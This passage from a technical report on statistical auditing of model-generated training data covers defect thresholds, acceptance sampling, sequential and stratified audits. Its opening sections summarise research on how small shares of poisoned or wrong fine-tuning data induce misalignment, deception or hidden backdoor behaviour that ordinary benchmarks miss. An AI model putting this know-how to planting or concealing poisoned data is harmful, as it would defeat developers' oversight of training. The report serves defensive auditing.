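| Original model, no fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that even the low end, 10–25% wrong data, "dramatically" degrades performance, but in their results they call its effects insignificant. Their data weakly support the second statement. By the rule of three, a model that gives no bad answers to 100 questions could still give them up to 3% of the time. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a rise in bad answers from 0% to 2%, which would matter a lot in a product with millions of users.

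Other tests give much lower figures for how much bad data a model can tolerate than the 10% these two studies might suggest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. They measured honesty by checking whether a model would contradict its own earlier answer when the prompt gave it a reason to lie. With 1% wrong advice, the honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

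One percent is the lowest share in any of these experiments, and the evidence for it is noisy. On a separate test of deception, Llama deceived in 25.7% of cases after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% when 5% of the data was wrong advice, 30.6% when 30% was, and 26.7% when 50% was. A real effect should not vary so erratically, so the 1% result is a reason for caution, not an established threshold. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed at shares of 5% to 20%, so a developer who checked only those would have noticed nothing.

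### The threshold depends on the test and the training method

The choice of test questions can affect measured misalignment more than the share of bad data does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the bad training examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these prompts 22% of the time, and GPT-4.1 31%. The effect was still visible when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

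For GPT-4o, raising the share of bad data from 20% to 90% increased the rate only from 22% to 25%. Most of the damage had therefore happened by 20%, and a filter that cut the share from 90% to 20% would have lowered the rate by only three percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also found signs of change when the share of bad examples was too low for their questions to detect it. A pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona" rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. They warn that their 25% and 75% figures are not lower bounds.

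Adding good data can make bad data more harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed set of planted examples that had no visible effect by themselves. When they added similar clean examples, the models learned the hidden behaviour, probably because the contrast taught them when to show it. With the size of the dataset fixed, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of planted examples and disappeared when every example was planted. A minimum number of planted examples was still necessary. Both the share and the number of bad items can therefore matter, and a developer cannot judge a set of bad examples by training on them alone.

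The error rate an audit should be able to detect also depends on the training method. Many developers train on preference data, in which each example is a pair of answers with a label for the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed a random share of the labels on 19,852 pairs and trained a small model on the result. A judge model then compared its answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two models were equally good.

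| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

Ordinary DPO gets steadily worse as the error rate rises, while the other two methods, which give less weight to labels that look wrong, still perform well at a 30% error rate. A developer who uses one of them could perhaps accept far more label errors. High error rates are apparently normal for this kind of data. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are unreliable.

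These tolerances do not apply directly to bad acceptances. Luo and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors partly cancelled out, whereas a filter's errors probably follow a pattern. In the researchers' simulations, the preference learned by ordinary DPO had an average angle error of 0.59 from the true preference when the label errors followed an irrelevant feature of the data, compared with 0.38 when they were random. Estimates of the damage from random errors also vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites an earlier result in which 10% more reversed labels cut the win rate by 30%, a much steeper fall than in the table.

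### Choosing a rate without a measured threshold

None of these studies measured the effect of bad revisions that had slipped past a filter. The researchers deliberately made or selected their bad examples, usually all of one kind, and most studies tested datasets with 5% or more bad examples. They therefore don't provide a measured threshold for a varied set of filter errors at 0.1% or 1%. Using a threshold from a different experiment is also risky because a reported misalignment rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training set-up, and is sensitive to the judge and its scoring threshold, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

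A developer could measure the threshold for its own pipeline. The discard pile contains realistic bad revisions. Once people have confirmed a few hundred of these, the developer can mix them into the accepted set at several known rates and train a small model on each mixture. The tests should include prompts that resemble the bad revisions, because Dubiński and colleagues would have missed most of the effect without such prompts.

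This experiment has two weaknesses. The discarded revisions are the ones the filter could detect, so they may be cruder than those it accepted. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. In Luo and colleagues' results, reversing 10% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's score by about 4 points, so reversing 1% might lower it by about 0.4 points. That is smaller than the typical difference of about one point between repeated training runs with the same share of errors.

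Until someone runs such an experiment, the tolerable error rate is a judgement. The developer should record the rate and its justification before the audit begins, for the same reason that the developer sets the default for doubtful items in advance.

### Separate rates for critical, major and minor defects

With a single tolerable rate, every bad acceptance counts as equally harmful. If a developer tolerates up to 0.6% bad revisions of any kind, a set of 100,000 could contain 600 sets of instructions for serious crimes and still meet the limit. Setting a separate limit for each class of defect prevents this. The limits below are one possible choice for a set of 100,000 revisions.

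| Class | Tolerable level | Reason for choosing it | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 items (0.1%) | The number of planted documents that was too few to create a backdoor | 2,950 |
| Major | 500 items (0.5%) | Half the lowest share at which Hu and colleagues saw honesty fall | 596 |
| Minor | 5,000 items (5%) | Little effect on what the model learns | 59 |

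These limits are illustrative, and the first relies on an analogy between sabotage and ordinary errors that may be too cautious or not cautious enough. The limit for critical defects is a fixed number of items because their harm may not shrink as the dataset grows. For a million revisions, the limit would still be 100 items, and the audit would need about 29,500 reviews.

The developer can draw one sample of 2,950 revisions instead of three separate samples, and reviewers can record the class of each defect. If 0.5% of revisions had major defects, the sample would contain about 15 such revisions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly half its value.

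How bad a revision looks to a reviewer may not reliably predict how it affects training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to individual training examples and concludes that sorting them into benign and harmful is too simple. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Ouyang and colleagues found the same for financial advice when 90% of the examples were wrong, but the opposite when 75% were. A cautious developer would therefore not class an error as minor just because it is hard to notice.

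### Weighing reviews against missed errors

The 95% chance of detection is a convention, and a developer who can put rough prices on reviews and mistakes can do better. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *q* the chance that the batch is bad, *p* the error rate if it is, and *L* the loss from training on it. Assume also that finding one bad item is enough to prevent the loss. The expected cost of an audit with *n* reviews is

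r × n + q × L × (1 − p)^n.

The first term rises with every review and the second falls. For small *p*, the total is lowest at about

n = ln(qLp / r) / p.

Suppose a review costs $5, there is a 10% chance that 1% of the revisions are bad, and training on such a batch would cost $200,000 to fix. Then qLp/r is 40, and the audit with the lowest expected total cost has about 370 reviews and a 97.5% chance of detection. If the loss were $2 million, the number of reviews would rise only to about 600. A rough estimate of the loss is therefore good enough when the error rate is 1%.

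The type of harm makes a much larger difference. Suppose the developer is worried about an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. If the harm is proportional to the share of bad data, the loss falls to $20,000. The first review then prevents an average loss of $2 but costs $5, so an audit for that rate is not worth its cost.

If a 0.1% error rate already puts enough bad items in the batch to cause the full harm, the loss is still $200,000. The cheapest audit then takes about 1,390 reviews and has a 75% chance of detection. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,600 more reviews, costing $8,000 but reducing the expected loss by only $4,000. The extra reviews would be worth paying for only if the true loss were at least twice the estimate, as it might well be for a defect that could kill someone.

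## How can a sample decide whether a whole batch is used?

A single critical defect may be reason enough to hold back a batch. Major defects need a rule that allows a few, because a developer who tolerates a rate of up to 0.5% should expect to find some in any large sample. One such rule is *acceptance sampling*, in which reviewers read a fixed number of randomly drawn items and the batch passes if they find no more than a fixed number of bad ones.

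The method comes from the American telephone industry. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, described it as an economical way to protect a buyer from defective material. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) provided ready-made plans from the Bell telephone system. They stressed that the number of defects in the sample is used only to decide what to do with the batch, not to estimate its quality.

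During the Second World War, the US military used acceptance sampling for bullets. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and testing none would have risked failures in battle, as NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains. Bell staff helped write the wartime plans, which grew into Military Standard 105, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). The last edition of that standard, from 1989, supplied the definitions of critical, major and minor defects. The Department of Defense cancelled the standard in 1995 and now points buyers to the newer military standard MIL-STD-1916 or the civilian standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4.

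### Two rates and two risks

A plan depends on four choices. The values below are an example.

| Choice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | An error rate at which the batch should nearly always pass | 1% |
| Unacceptable rate | An error rate at which the batch should rarely pass | 3% |
| Producer's risk | The chance that a batch at the acceptable rate fails | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | The chance that a batch at the unacceptable rate passes | 10% |

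The names come from trade between companies, but Dodge and Romig also applied them to two departments of one factory. At an AI developer, the team that runs the pipeline is the producer and the team that trains the model is the consumer. The tolerable rate from the previous section is the natural choice for the unacceptable rate. Batches with error rates between the acceptable and unacceptable rates may pass or fail, so a developer who does not want to train on 2% bad data should not set the unacceptable rate at 3%.

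Dodge and Romig used a consumer's risk of 10% because they had found it the most useful value in practice. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, objects to fixing both risks by convention and argues that they should depend on batch size and costs. This criticism is fair because a wrong decision about 100,000 revisions usually does more harm than one about 1,000, which justifies a smaller risk for the larger batch.

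### Finding the smallest plan

A plan consists of a sample size *n* and an *acceptance number c*, the largest number of bad items the sample may contain if the batch is to pass. When the batch is much larger than the sample, the chance of passing at error rate *p* is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. No formula gives the best *n* and *c* directly, so statisticians search for them. Klie and colleagues set out the steps, which for the example are:

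1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest sample with which a 1% batch still passes at least 95% of the time.
3. Find the smallest sample with which a 3% batch passes at most 10% of the time.
4. If the smallest sample is no larger than the largest one, use it. Otherwise, raise *c* by one and repeat.

The table shows some of the results.

| Bad items allowed (c) | Largest sample that is fair to a 1% batch | Smallest sample that stops a 3% batch |
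|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 76 |
| 1 | 35 | 129 |
| 3 | 137 | 221 |
| 6 | 329 | 349 |
| 7 | 399 | 390 |

No sample size is possible if six bad items are allowed, because it would have to be both at most 329 and at least 349. Seven is the smallest number that works, so the reviewers read 390 revisions, and the batch passes if they find seven or fewer bad ones. The exact producer's risk is 4.5% and the consumer's risk is 9.99%. Klie and colleagues published a Python package for this calculation, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* demonstrates two packages for the statistical language R.

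The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan gives the chance that a batch passes at each possible error rate. Bell engineers called it the "probability of acceptance curve". According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, the modern name came from Colonel H. H. Zornig, director of a US Army ballistics laboratory. Here are some points on the curves of two plans.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 76 reviews, none bad | Chance of passing: 390 reviews, at most 7 bad |
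|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 32% | 77% |
| 2% | 22% | 48% |
| 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 4% | 4% | 1% |

Both plans reject nine out of ten batches with a 3% error rate, but the smaller plan also rejects more than half of the batches with a 1% error rate. A team that has to throw away good data every other week will probably stop trusting the audit. The larger plan's 314 extra reviews make it less likely to reject good batches.

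The sample must be larger when the two rates are lower or closer together. Dividing both rates by six, so that the unacceptable rate is the 0.5% suggested earlier for major defects, raises the sample size to about 2,350 and leaves *c* at seven. To separate 1% from 2% with the same risks, reviewers must read 1,235 items and accept the batch if at most 18 are bad.

Some factories used to avoid these calculations by sampling a fixed percentage of every batch. *Statistical Quality Control* shows how the pass rate then depends on batch size, using a 10% sample with no defects allowed. If 4% of the items are defective, a batch of 50 passes 81% of the time, a batch of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. A producer could therefore get almost any material accepted by delivering it in small batches. A data supplier could do the same with small files if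 a developer checked a tenth of each one.

### The chance that an accepted batch is bad

Consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes. As with a clean sample, the chance that a batch is bad after it has passed also depends on how common bad batches were beforehand, so a consumer's risk of 10% does not mean that only 10% of the batches that pass are bad. Klie and colleagues make a related mistake when they write that the error rate of an accepted batch is below the acceptable rate "with a chance of β", their symbol for consumer's risk.

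Suppose every batch has an error rate of either 1% or 3%, and the developer uses the plan with 390 reviews.

| Share of batches at 3% before the audit | Share at 3% among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 48% |

The same pass is reassuring for a good pipeline and close to a coin toss for a poor one.

Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, use a Bayesian method with an explicit prior to calculate what an organisation can truthfully advertise about the accuracy of its database. They reject acceptance sampling because, unlike their method, it cannot support a claim such as "there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong". For a database of 300 records, the organisation may make that claim after checking 50 records without an error, 77 with one error, or 101 with two.

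Their prior is very pessimistic, although they describe it as neutral. It treats every possible number of wrong records, from 0 to 300, as equally likely, which implies a roughly 95% chance that more than 5% of the records are wrong. An organisation with a decent track record could use a more favourable prior to justify a smaller sample, but a sceptical customer might still ask where that prior came from.

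### Stopping early

When a batch is very good or very bad, the first hundred or so reviews often make the result fairly clear. Dodge and Romig used this in *double sampling*, where reviewers draw a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. For the 1% and 3% rates, one such plan starts with 275 reviews. The batch passes if at most 4 are bad and fails if 10 or more are. If 5 to 9 are bad, the reviewers read another 275, and the batch passes if the two samples together contain at most 9 bad items. The producer's risk is 3.7% and the consumer's risk is 9.5%.

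The statistician Abraham Wald took the idea further in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which allows a decision after every item. The auditor keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be at 3% to how likely they would be at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A bad item is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A good item multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. With producer's risk α and consumer's risk β, the batch

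- fails when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 0.90/0.05 = 18, and
- passes when it falls to β/(1 − α), which is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105.

A batch passes after 111 reviews if the sample has no bad items, and each bad item delays the pass by about 55 reviews. A batch fails quickly if bad items are common, for example if three of the first 22 items reviewed are bad. The average numbers of reviews compare as follows.

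| Plan | Batch at 1% | Batch at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 390 | 390 |
| Double sample | 314 | 441 |
| Wald's test | about 220 | about 180 |

The double plan needs fewer than 441 reviews for a bad batch if the reviewers stop as soon as they find the tenth bad item. Wald's test needs the most reviews on average when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, with an average of about 290 near 1.8%. Some audits need far more than the average. Klie and colleagues recommend forcing a decision when the number of reviews reaches the size of the single sample.

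When several people review items at once in a sequential audit, the auditor should enter results in the order of the random draw, not the order in which reviewers finish. Easy items take less time, and if they are also more often good, the first results will make the batch look better than it is.

### A trial on two datasets with known errors

Klie and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets that earlier researchers had checked for errors. CoNLL 2003 consists of sentences in which people labelled names, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences (6.42%) contain an error. IMDb consists of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and 499 of its 24,799 labels (2.01%) are wrong.

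The researchers used two sets of requirements. The strict one has an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 3%, a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The relaxed one has rates of 2% and 5% and risks of 5% and 20%. For comparison, they calculated how many reviews it would take to estimate the error rate with a confidence interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point (strict) or 2 percentage points (relaxed). They simulated each audit 1,000 times, and the table shows the average number of reviews.

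| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDb, strict | IMDb, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Single sample | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sample, stopping early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, no limit | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, with a limit | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

CoNLL failed almost every time under both sets of requirements, as it should. Under the strict requirements, IMDb's 2.01% is in the middle of the range where either result is allowed, and its results were mixed. Under the relaxed requirements, it is almost exactly at the acceptable rate, and most samples passed except under the sequential test with no limit, which also needed an average of 620 reviews.

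The paper's main claim is that acceptance sampling can save up to half of the reviews needed for an interval. The sequential test with a limit achieved this on IMDb under the strict requirements (462 reviews against 992). It saved much more on CoNLL, because the test needs few reviews to reject a very bad dataset. A single sample saved about 30% at best, and on IMDb under the relaxed requirements it needed more reviews than the interval. The comparison is also loose, since an interval of plus or minus 1 point and a choice between 1% and 3% give different guarantees.

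The published plan sizes do not match the stated risks. Recalculating the single-sample plans for IMDb gives about 550 reviews under the strict requirements and 230 under the relaxed ones, compared with the published 682 and 305. The published figures fit consumer's risks of 5% and 10%, half the stated values. Acceptance sampling therefore needs somewhat fewer reviews than the table suggests, but anyone using one of these plans would need to recalculate it first.

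### What to do with a batch that fails

For batches that fail, Dodge and Romig proposed inspecting every remaining item and replacing all the defective ones, which statisticians call *rectifying inspection*. This changes which plan needs the least inspection, because a good batch that fails by chance now requires a full inspection.

In their example, batches contain 1,000 items, 0.45% of items are normally defective, and a batch with 3% defective items may pass at most 10% of the time. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets that condition, but 29% of normal batches fail and must be checked in full, so inspectors check an average of 340 items per batch. A sample of 170 with up to two defects allowed lowers the average to 205, the minimum possible. Larger samples add more checks than they save.

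The effect is much stronger for a batch of 100,000 revisions. If the error rate is normally 1%, the plan with 390 reviews requires an average of about 4,800 reviews per batch, nearly all of them in the 4.5% of batches that fail. Reviewing a sample of about 800 revisions and allowing up to 17 or 18 bad ones gives the same protection against a batch with a 3% error rate and reduces the average to about 900.

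Rectifying inspection also limits the error rate of the data that comes out of the audit. If a producer delivers batch after batch at rate *p*, the *average outgoing quality* is

p × P(pass) × (N − n)/N,

where *N* is the batch size. The last factor is there because inspectors also replace the bad items they find in the sample. For batches of 100,000 and the plan with 390 reviews, the averages are as follows.

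| Error rate before the audit | Average error rate after it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.95% |
| 1.5% | 1.14% |
| 2% | 0.96% |
| 3% | 0.30% |

The average never rises much above 1.14%, whatever the pipeline produces. A pipeline at 3% ends up with cleaner data than one at 1%, because reviewers read and repair nine-tenths of its batches in full. Individual batches vary widely, though, and one in ten from the 3% pipeline still goes into training with almost all of its 3,000 bad revisions. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never miss a defect.

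Few developers could review all 100,000 revisions, which would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. It would usually take less work to discard the batch, or to study the bad revisions in the sample, improve the filter and run it again on the whole batch. Removing only the bad revisions that reviewers found would barely improve the batch, since a sample of 390 from a batch with 3% bad revisions contains about 12 of the 3,000.

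The repaired batch then needs a new random sample. The developer used the old one to improve the filter, so the filter may catch the mistakes in that sample and still miss similar ones elsewhere.

### Sampling again until the batch passes

A new audit makes sense after a real repair. Without one, it is simply another chance for a bad batch to pass. If a batch at the unacceptable rate passes 10% of the time, the chance that it passes at least one of five independent audits is

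1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

The five samples together contain 1,950 reviews, enough to clearly distinguish a 3% error rate (about 58 bad revisions) from a 1% rate (about 20). The mistake is to discard the four samples that failed and report only the one that passed.

A developer could, without intending to cheat, keep auditing a batch until it passes. A team might discard the first sample because a reviewer was new, or change one line of a prompt and call the result a new batch. One remedy is to decide in advance how many audits a batch may have and divide the allowed risk of accepting a bad batch between them. With five audits at 2% each, the total risk stays below 10%, but each audit needs about 670 reviews instead of 390.

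Extending a sample causes a subtler form of the same problem. Suppose the tolerable rate is 1%. A team can show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower by finding no bad items in 299 reviews, at most one in 473, at most two in 628, or at most three in 773. If the team chooses one of these rules beforehand, it has a 5% risk of passing a batch whose true rate is exactly 1%. But a team that starts with 299 reviews and moves to the next rule whenever it finds more bad items than the current one allows has four chances to pass the batch, which raises the risk to about 11%.

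Spencer and Kevan de Lopez face this problem too, because their organisation may stop at many points. They calculate that the chance of wrongly making the 5% claim stays below 10%, which they consider acceptable for advertising. For uses where that risk is not acceptable, they suggest removing some of the stopping points.

### Audits that can stop at any time

*Confidence sequences* solve the problem without a fixed list of stopping points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for a sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true rate. The auditor can therefore look at the results after every item and stop for any reason, including that they look good.

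Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, construct such sequences from imaginary bets. A simple version for revisions works like this. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that 1% of the batch is bad. The gambler's money grows by about 0.81% after each good revision and falls by 80% after each bad one. If the rate really is 1%, the bet is fair, because

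0.99 × 1.0081 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.

If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the gambler reaches $20, the auditor can reject every rate of 1% or more, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong.

With no bad items, this happens after 373 reviews. Each bad item adds 201 more.

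| Bad items found | Reviews needed, sample size fixed in advance | Reviews needed, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires about a fifth to a quarter more reviews here, which seems worthwhile for a team that is likely to look at the results anyway. To get a full interval, the auditor places similar bets against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached $20. Each bet can depend on earlier results, but the auditor must fix it before seeing the next item.

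Shekhar and colleagues developed the method for accountants who check a company's transactions by hand and want to know what fraction of the total money is misstated. They stop checking once the interval is narrow enough. Large transactions matter more, so the method usually samples them with higher probability and corrects for this in the estimate. It can also use scores from an AI system that tries to predict the misstatements, as a later section discusses.

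In simulations with an interval width of 5 points, drawing transactions in proportion to their value took far fewer checks than drawing them uniformly when a few transactions held most of the money. Uniform sampling that relied on the bets alone had to check every transaction. Sampling by value would help little if all revisions counted equally. It could help more if the developer cared about the share of bad text instead of the share of bad items, since long revisions would then count for more.

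### The objection from Mood and Deming

Some statisticians have argued that acceptance sampling is pointless. Puntel (1995) recounts their argument in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis on checking parts for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors. In 1950, W. Edwards Deming used a theorem published by Alexander Mood in 1943 to show that the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. If so, a sample with no defects is no evidence that the other items are good.

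The theorem holds for a perfectly stable process, in which every item has the same known chance of being bad, regardless of the others. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a process that makes 4% defective items in batches of 50. Inspectors accept a batch if a sample of 5 has no defects. They reject 18.5% of the batches, yet the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. The improvement comes entirely from the five sampled items, which are known to be good, while the other 45 are still 4% defective on average.

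Hald agrees that a producer with such a process should accept every batch without inspection. In his view, the reason to sample is that sooner or later something goes wrong and the process produces unusually bad batches. He adds that, in his experience, quality usually varies between batches even in normal production.

The theorem also does not apply when the error rate is unknown, as it usually is for a new set of revisions. Suppose again that the rate is either 1% or 3%, with equal probability, and the developer reads 390 revisions. If the batch passes, the expected share of bad revisions among those unread is 1.2%. If it fails, the share is 2.9%. The sample is informative because it helps show which rate the batch has. If the developer already knew the rate was 1%, the expected share would be 1% whether the batch passed or failed.

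Deming's later work supports sampling for this purpose. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) gives the number of defective units in a finished batch as an example of an enumerative question. He writes that a study of this kind can reduce sampling error to any chosen level, but he considers it impossible to calculate the risk of a wrong decision about a process and its future output.

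Deming's alternative to acceptance sampling was to inspect either everything or nothing. The choice depends on a break-even error rate, which is the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting one bad item through. His rule is to inspect nothing if the average error rate is below break-even and everything if it is above. If a review costs $5 and each bad revision that gets through costs $200, the break-even rate is 2.5%. A batch of 100,000 revisions with a 1% error rate should then go into training without review, while at 3% it would be worth spending $500,000 on reviews to avoid a loss of $600,000.

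Puntel points out that this rule requires an accurate error rate, which only inspecting items can provide and which may later change. The costs are also hard to estimate. These replies seem right for model-written data, where the process can easily change. But the objection is partly right for a pipeline that has run unchanged for months and passed many audits with error rates of about 1%. Under the plan with 390 reviews, about one in 22 of its batches would fail by chance, even though they were no worse than the others. Its developer could reasonably audit less often and return to full samples whenever the pipeline changes.

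## How should reviews be divided among risky and ordinary categories?

A simple random sample gives every revision the same chance of review, even when the developer knows some kinds of revision go wrong more often. Answers about drug doses or weapons, for example, are probably riskier than answers about grammar. An auditor can use this knowledge to divide the accepted set into *strata*, categories fixed before sampling, and draw a separate random sample from each.

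The risky category needs somewhat more than its proportional share of reviews if the auditor wants to measure the overall error rate well, and far more if the auditor wants to find rare faults within that category.

Suppose an accepted set of 100,000 revisions has an error rate of 1.8%, as in the earlier example. It consists of 90,000 ordinary revisions, of which 1% are bad, and 10,000 risky ones, of which 9% are bad, so each category contains 900 bad revisions. The team can do 600 reviews.

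### Combining the samples

To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each category's error rate by its size:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …,

where W is a category's share of the accepted set and p̂ with a subscript is the error rate in that category's sample. If reviewers find 5 bad revisions among 455 ordinary ones and 13 among 145 risky ones, the estimate is

0.9 × 5/455 + 0.1 × 13/145 = 1.9%.

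Each bad ordinary revision in the sample stands for about 198 in the full set, and each bad risky one stands for about 69.

Leaving out the weights can badly distort the result. If the team reads 300 revisions from each category, it should find about 3 bad ordinary ones and 27 bad risky ones. Dividing 30 by 600 gives an error rate of 5%, almost three times the true rate of 1.8%, which the team would get by applying the weights.

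The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ W² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N),

where *p*, *n* and *N* are each category's error rate, number of reviews and size. The last factor is close to 1 if reviewers read only a small part of each category. For the sample with 5 and 13 bad revisions, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.50 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 2.9%.

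This interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval, because a category with no errors in its sample adds nothing to the estimated uncertainty. Finding no errors also gives a higher upper bound on the overall error rate when the auditor has moved reviews away from the ordinary category, which is the largest, because all the remaining errors could be there. With 600 error-free reviews, the upper bound is 0.50% for a simple random sample, 0.59% for 455 ordinary and 145 risky reviews, and 0.89% for 300 of each.

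### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

*Proportional allocation* gives each category the same share of the reviews as it has of the accepted set. *Equal allocation* gives every category the same number. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman developed in 1934, minimises the variance of the overall estimate. It sets each category's number of reviews in proportion to

W × √[p(1 − p)],

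so a category gets more reviews if it is large or if its error rate is closer to 50%. For the ordinary revisions this is 0.9 × 0.0995 = 0.0895, and for the risky ones it is 0.1 × 0.286 = 0.0286. The risky category therefore gets 24% of the 600 reviews, or about 145.

The table compares the results. The design effect is the variance divided by that of a simple random sample of the same size.

| Method | Ordinary reviews | Risky reviews | Standard error (points) | Design effect | Chance of finding a fault in 1% of risky items |
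|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 540 | about 60 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 45% |
| Proportional | 540 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 45% |
| Neyman | 455 | 145 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 77% |
| Equal | 300 | 300 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 95% |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about a fifth, so 600 reviews give the same precision as about 760 in a simple random sample. Equal allocation does not improve the overall estimate, because in this example it happens to divide reviews in proportion to the number of bad items in each category, and that rule always gives exactly the variance of a simple random sample. Concentrating reviews where the errors are therefore does not by itself make the overall estimate more precise.

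The exact division matters little near the optimum. Assigning anywhere from 100 to 200 reviews to the risky categories still cuts the variance by about 18%, so the auditor needs only a rough idea of the error rates.

The gain depends much more on how well the categories separate good revisions from bad ones. Suppose the overall rate is still 1.8%, but 17.1% of risky revisions are bad and only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Neyman allocation then assigns 342 of the 600 reviews to the risky category and cuts the variance by 75%.

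### A test with known answers

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers knew that 80.54% of the answers were correct, so they could simulate an audit 5,000 times and measure each estimate's error. They stratified the answers by the model's own confidence, using five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, and merged neighbouring bands until each had at least 25 answers.

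With 200 reviews, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation was much less precise than sampling without categories, and about as precise as a random sample of 75. The model was highly confident in most of its answers, so equal allocation put most of the reviews in small categories that hardly affected the overall result.

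The model's confidence did not have to be accurate for this to work, because even a badly calibrated score can sort answers into groups with different error rates. Random sampling within each group then measures those rates. On a second benchmark, all eight models that Choi and colleagues tested were overconfident, by as much as 59.6 points on average.

The Neyman result is a best case because the researchers calculated the allocation from the true error rates, which no auditor would know. Even so, Neyman allocation improved on proportional allocation by only 0.05 points. The advantage should be larger when errors are rare and concentrated in a small category, as in the example with 600 reviews, but the researchers did not test that case in this experiment.

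Choi and colleagues also derive a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The guarantee holds whatever the error rates are and is tightest under proportional allocation, but it is too loose to be useful when errors are rare. Guaranteeing a margin of half a percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 73,800 reviews.

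### Measuring the whole or finding rare serious faults

Suppose that 1% of the risky revisions, or 100 revisions (0.1% of the accepted set), contain a critical defect, such as a fatal drug dose. A simple random sample of 600 has a 45% chance of including at least one. Neyman allocation raises the chance to 77%, and assigning 300 reviews to the risky category raises it to 95%.

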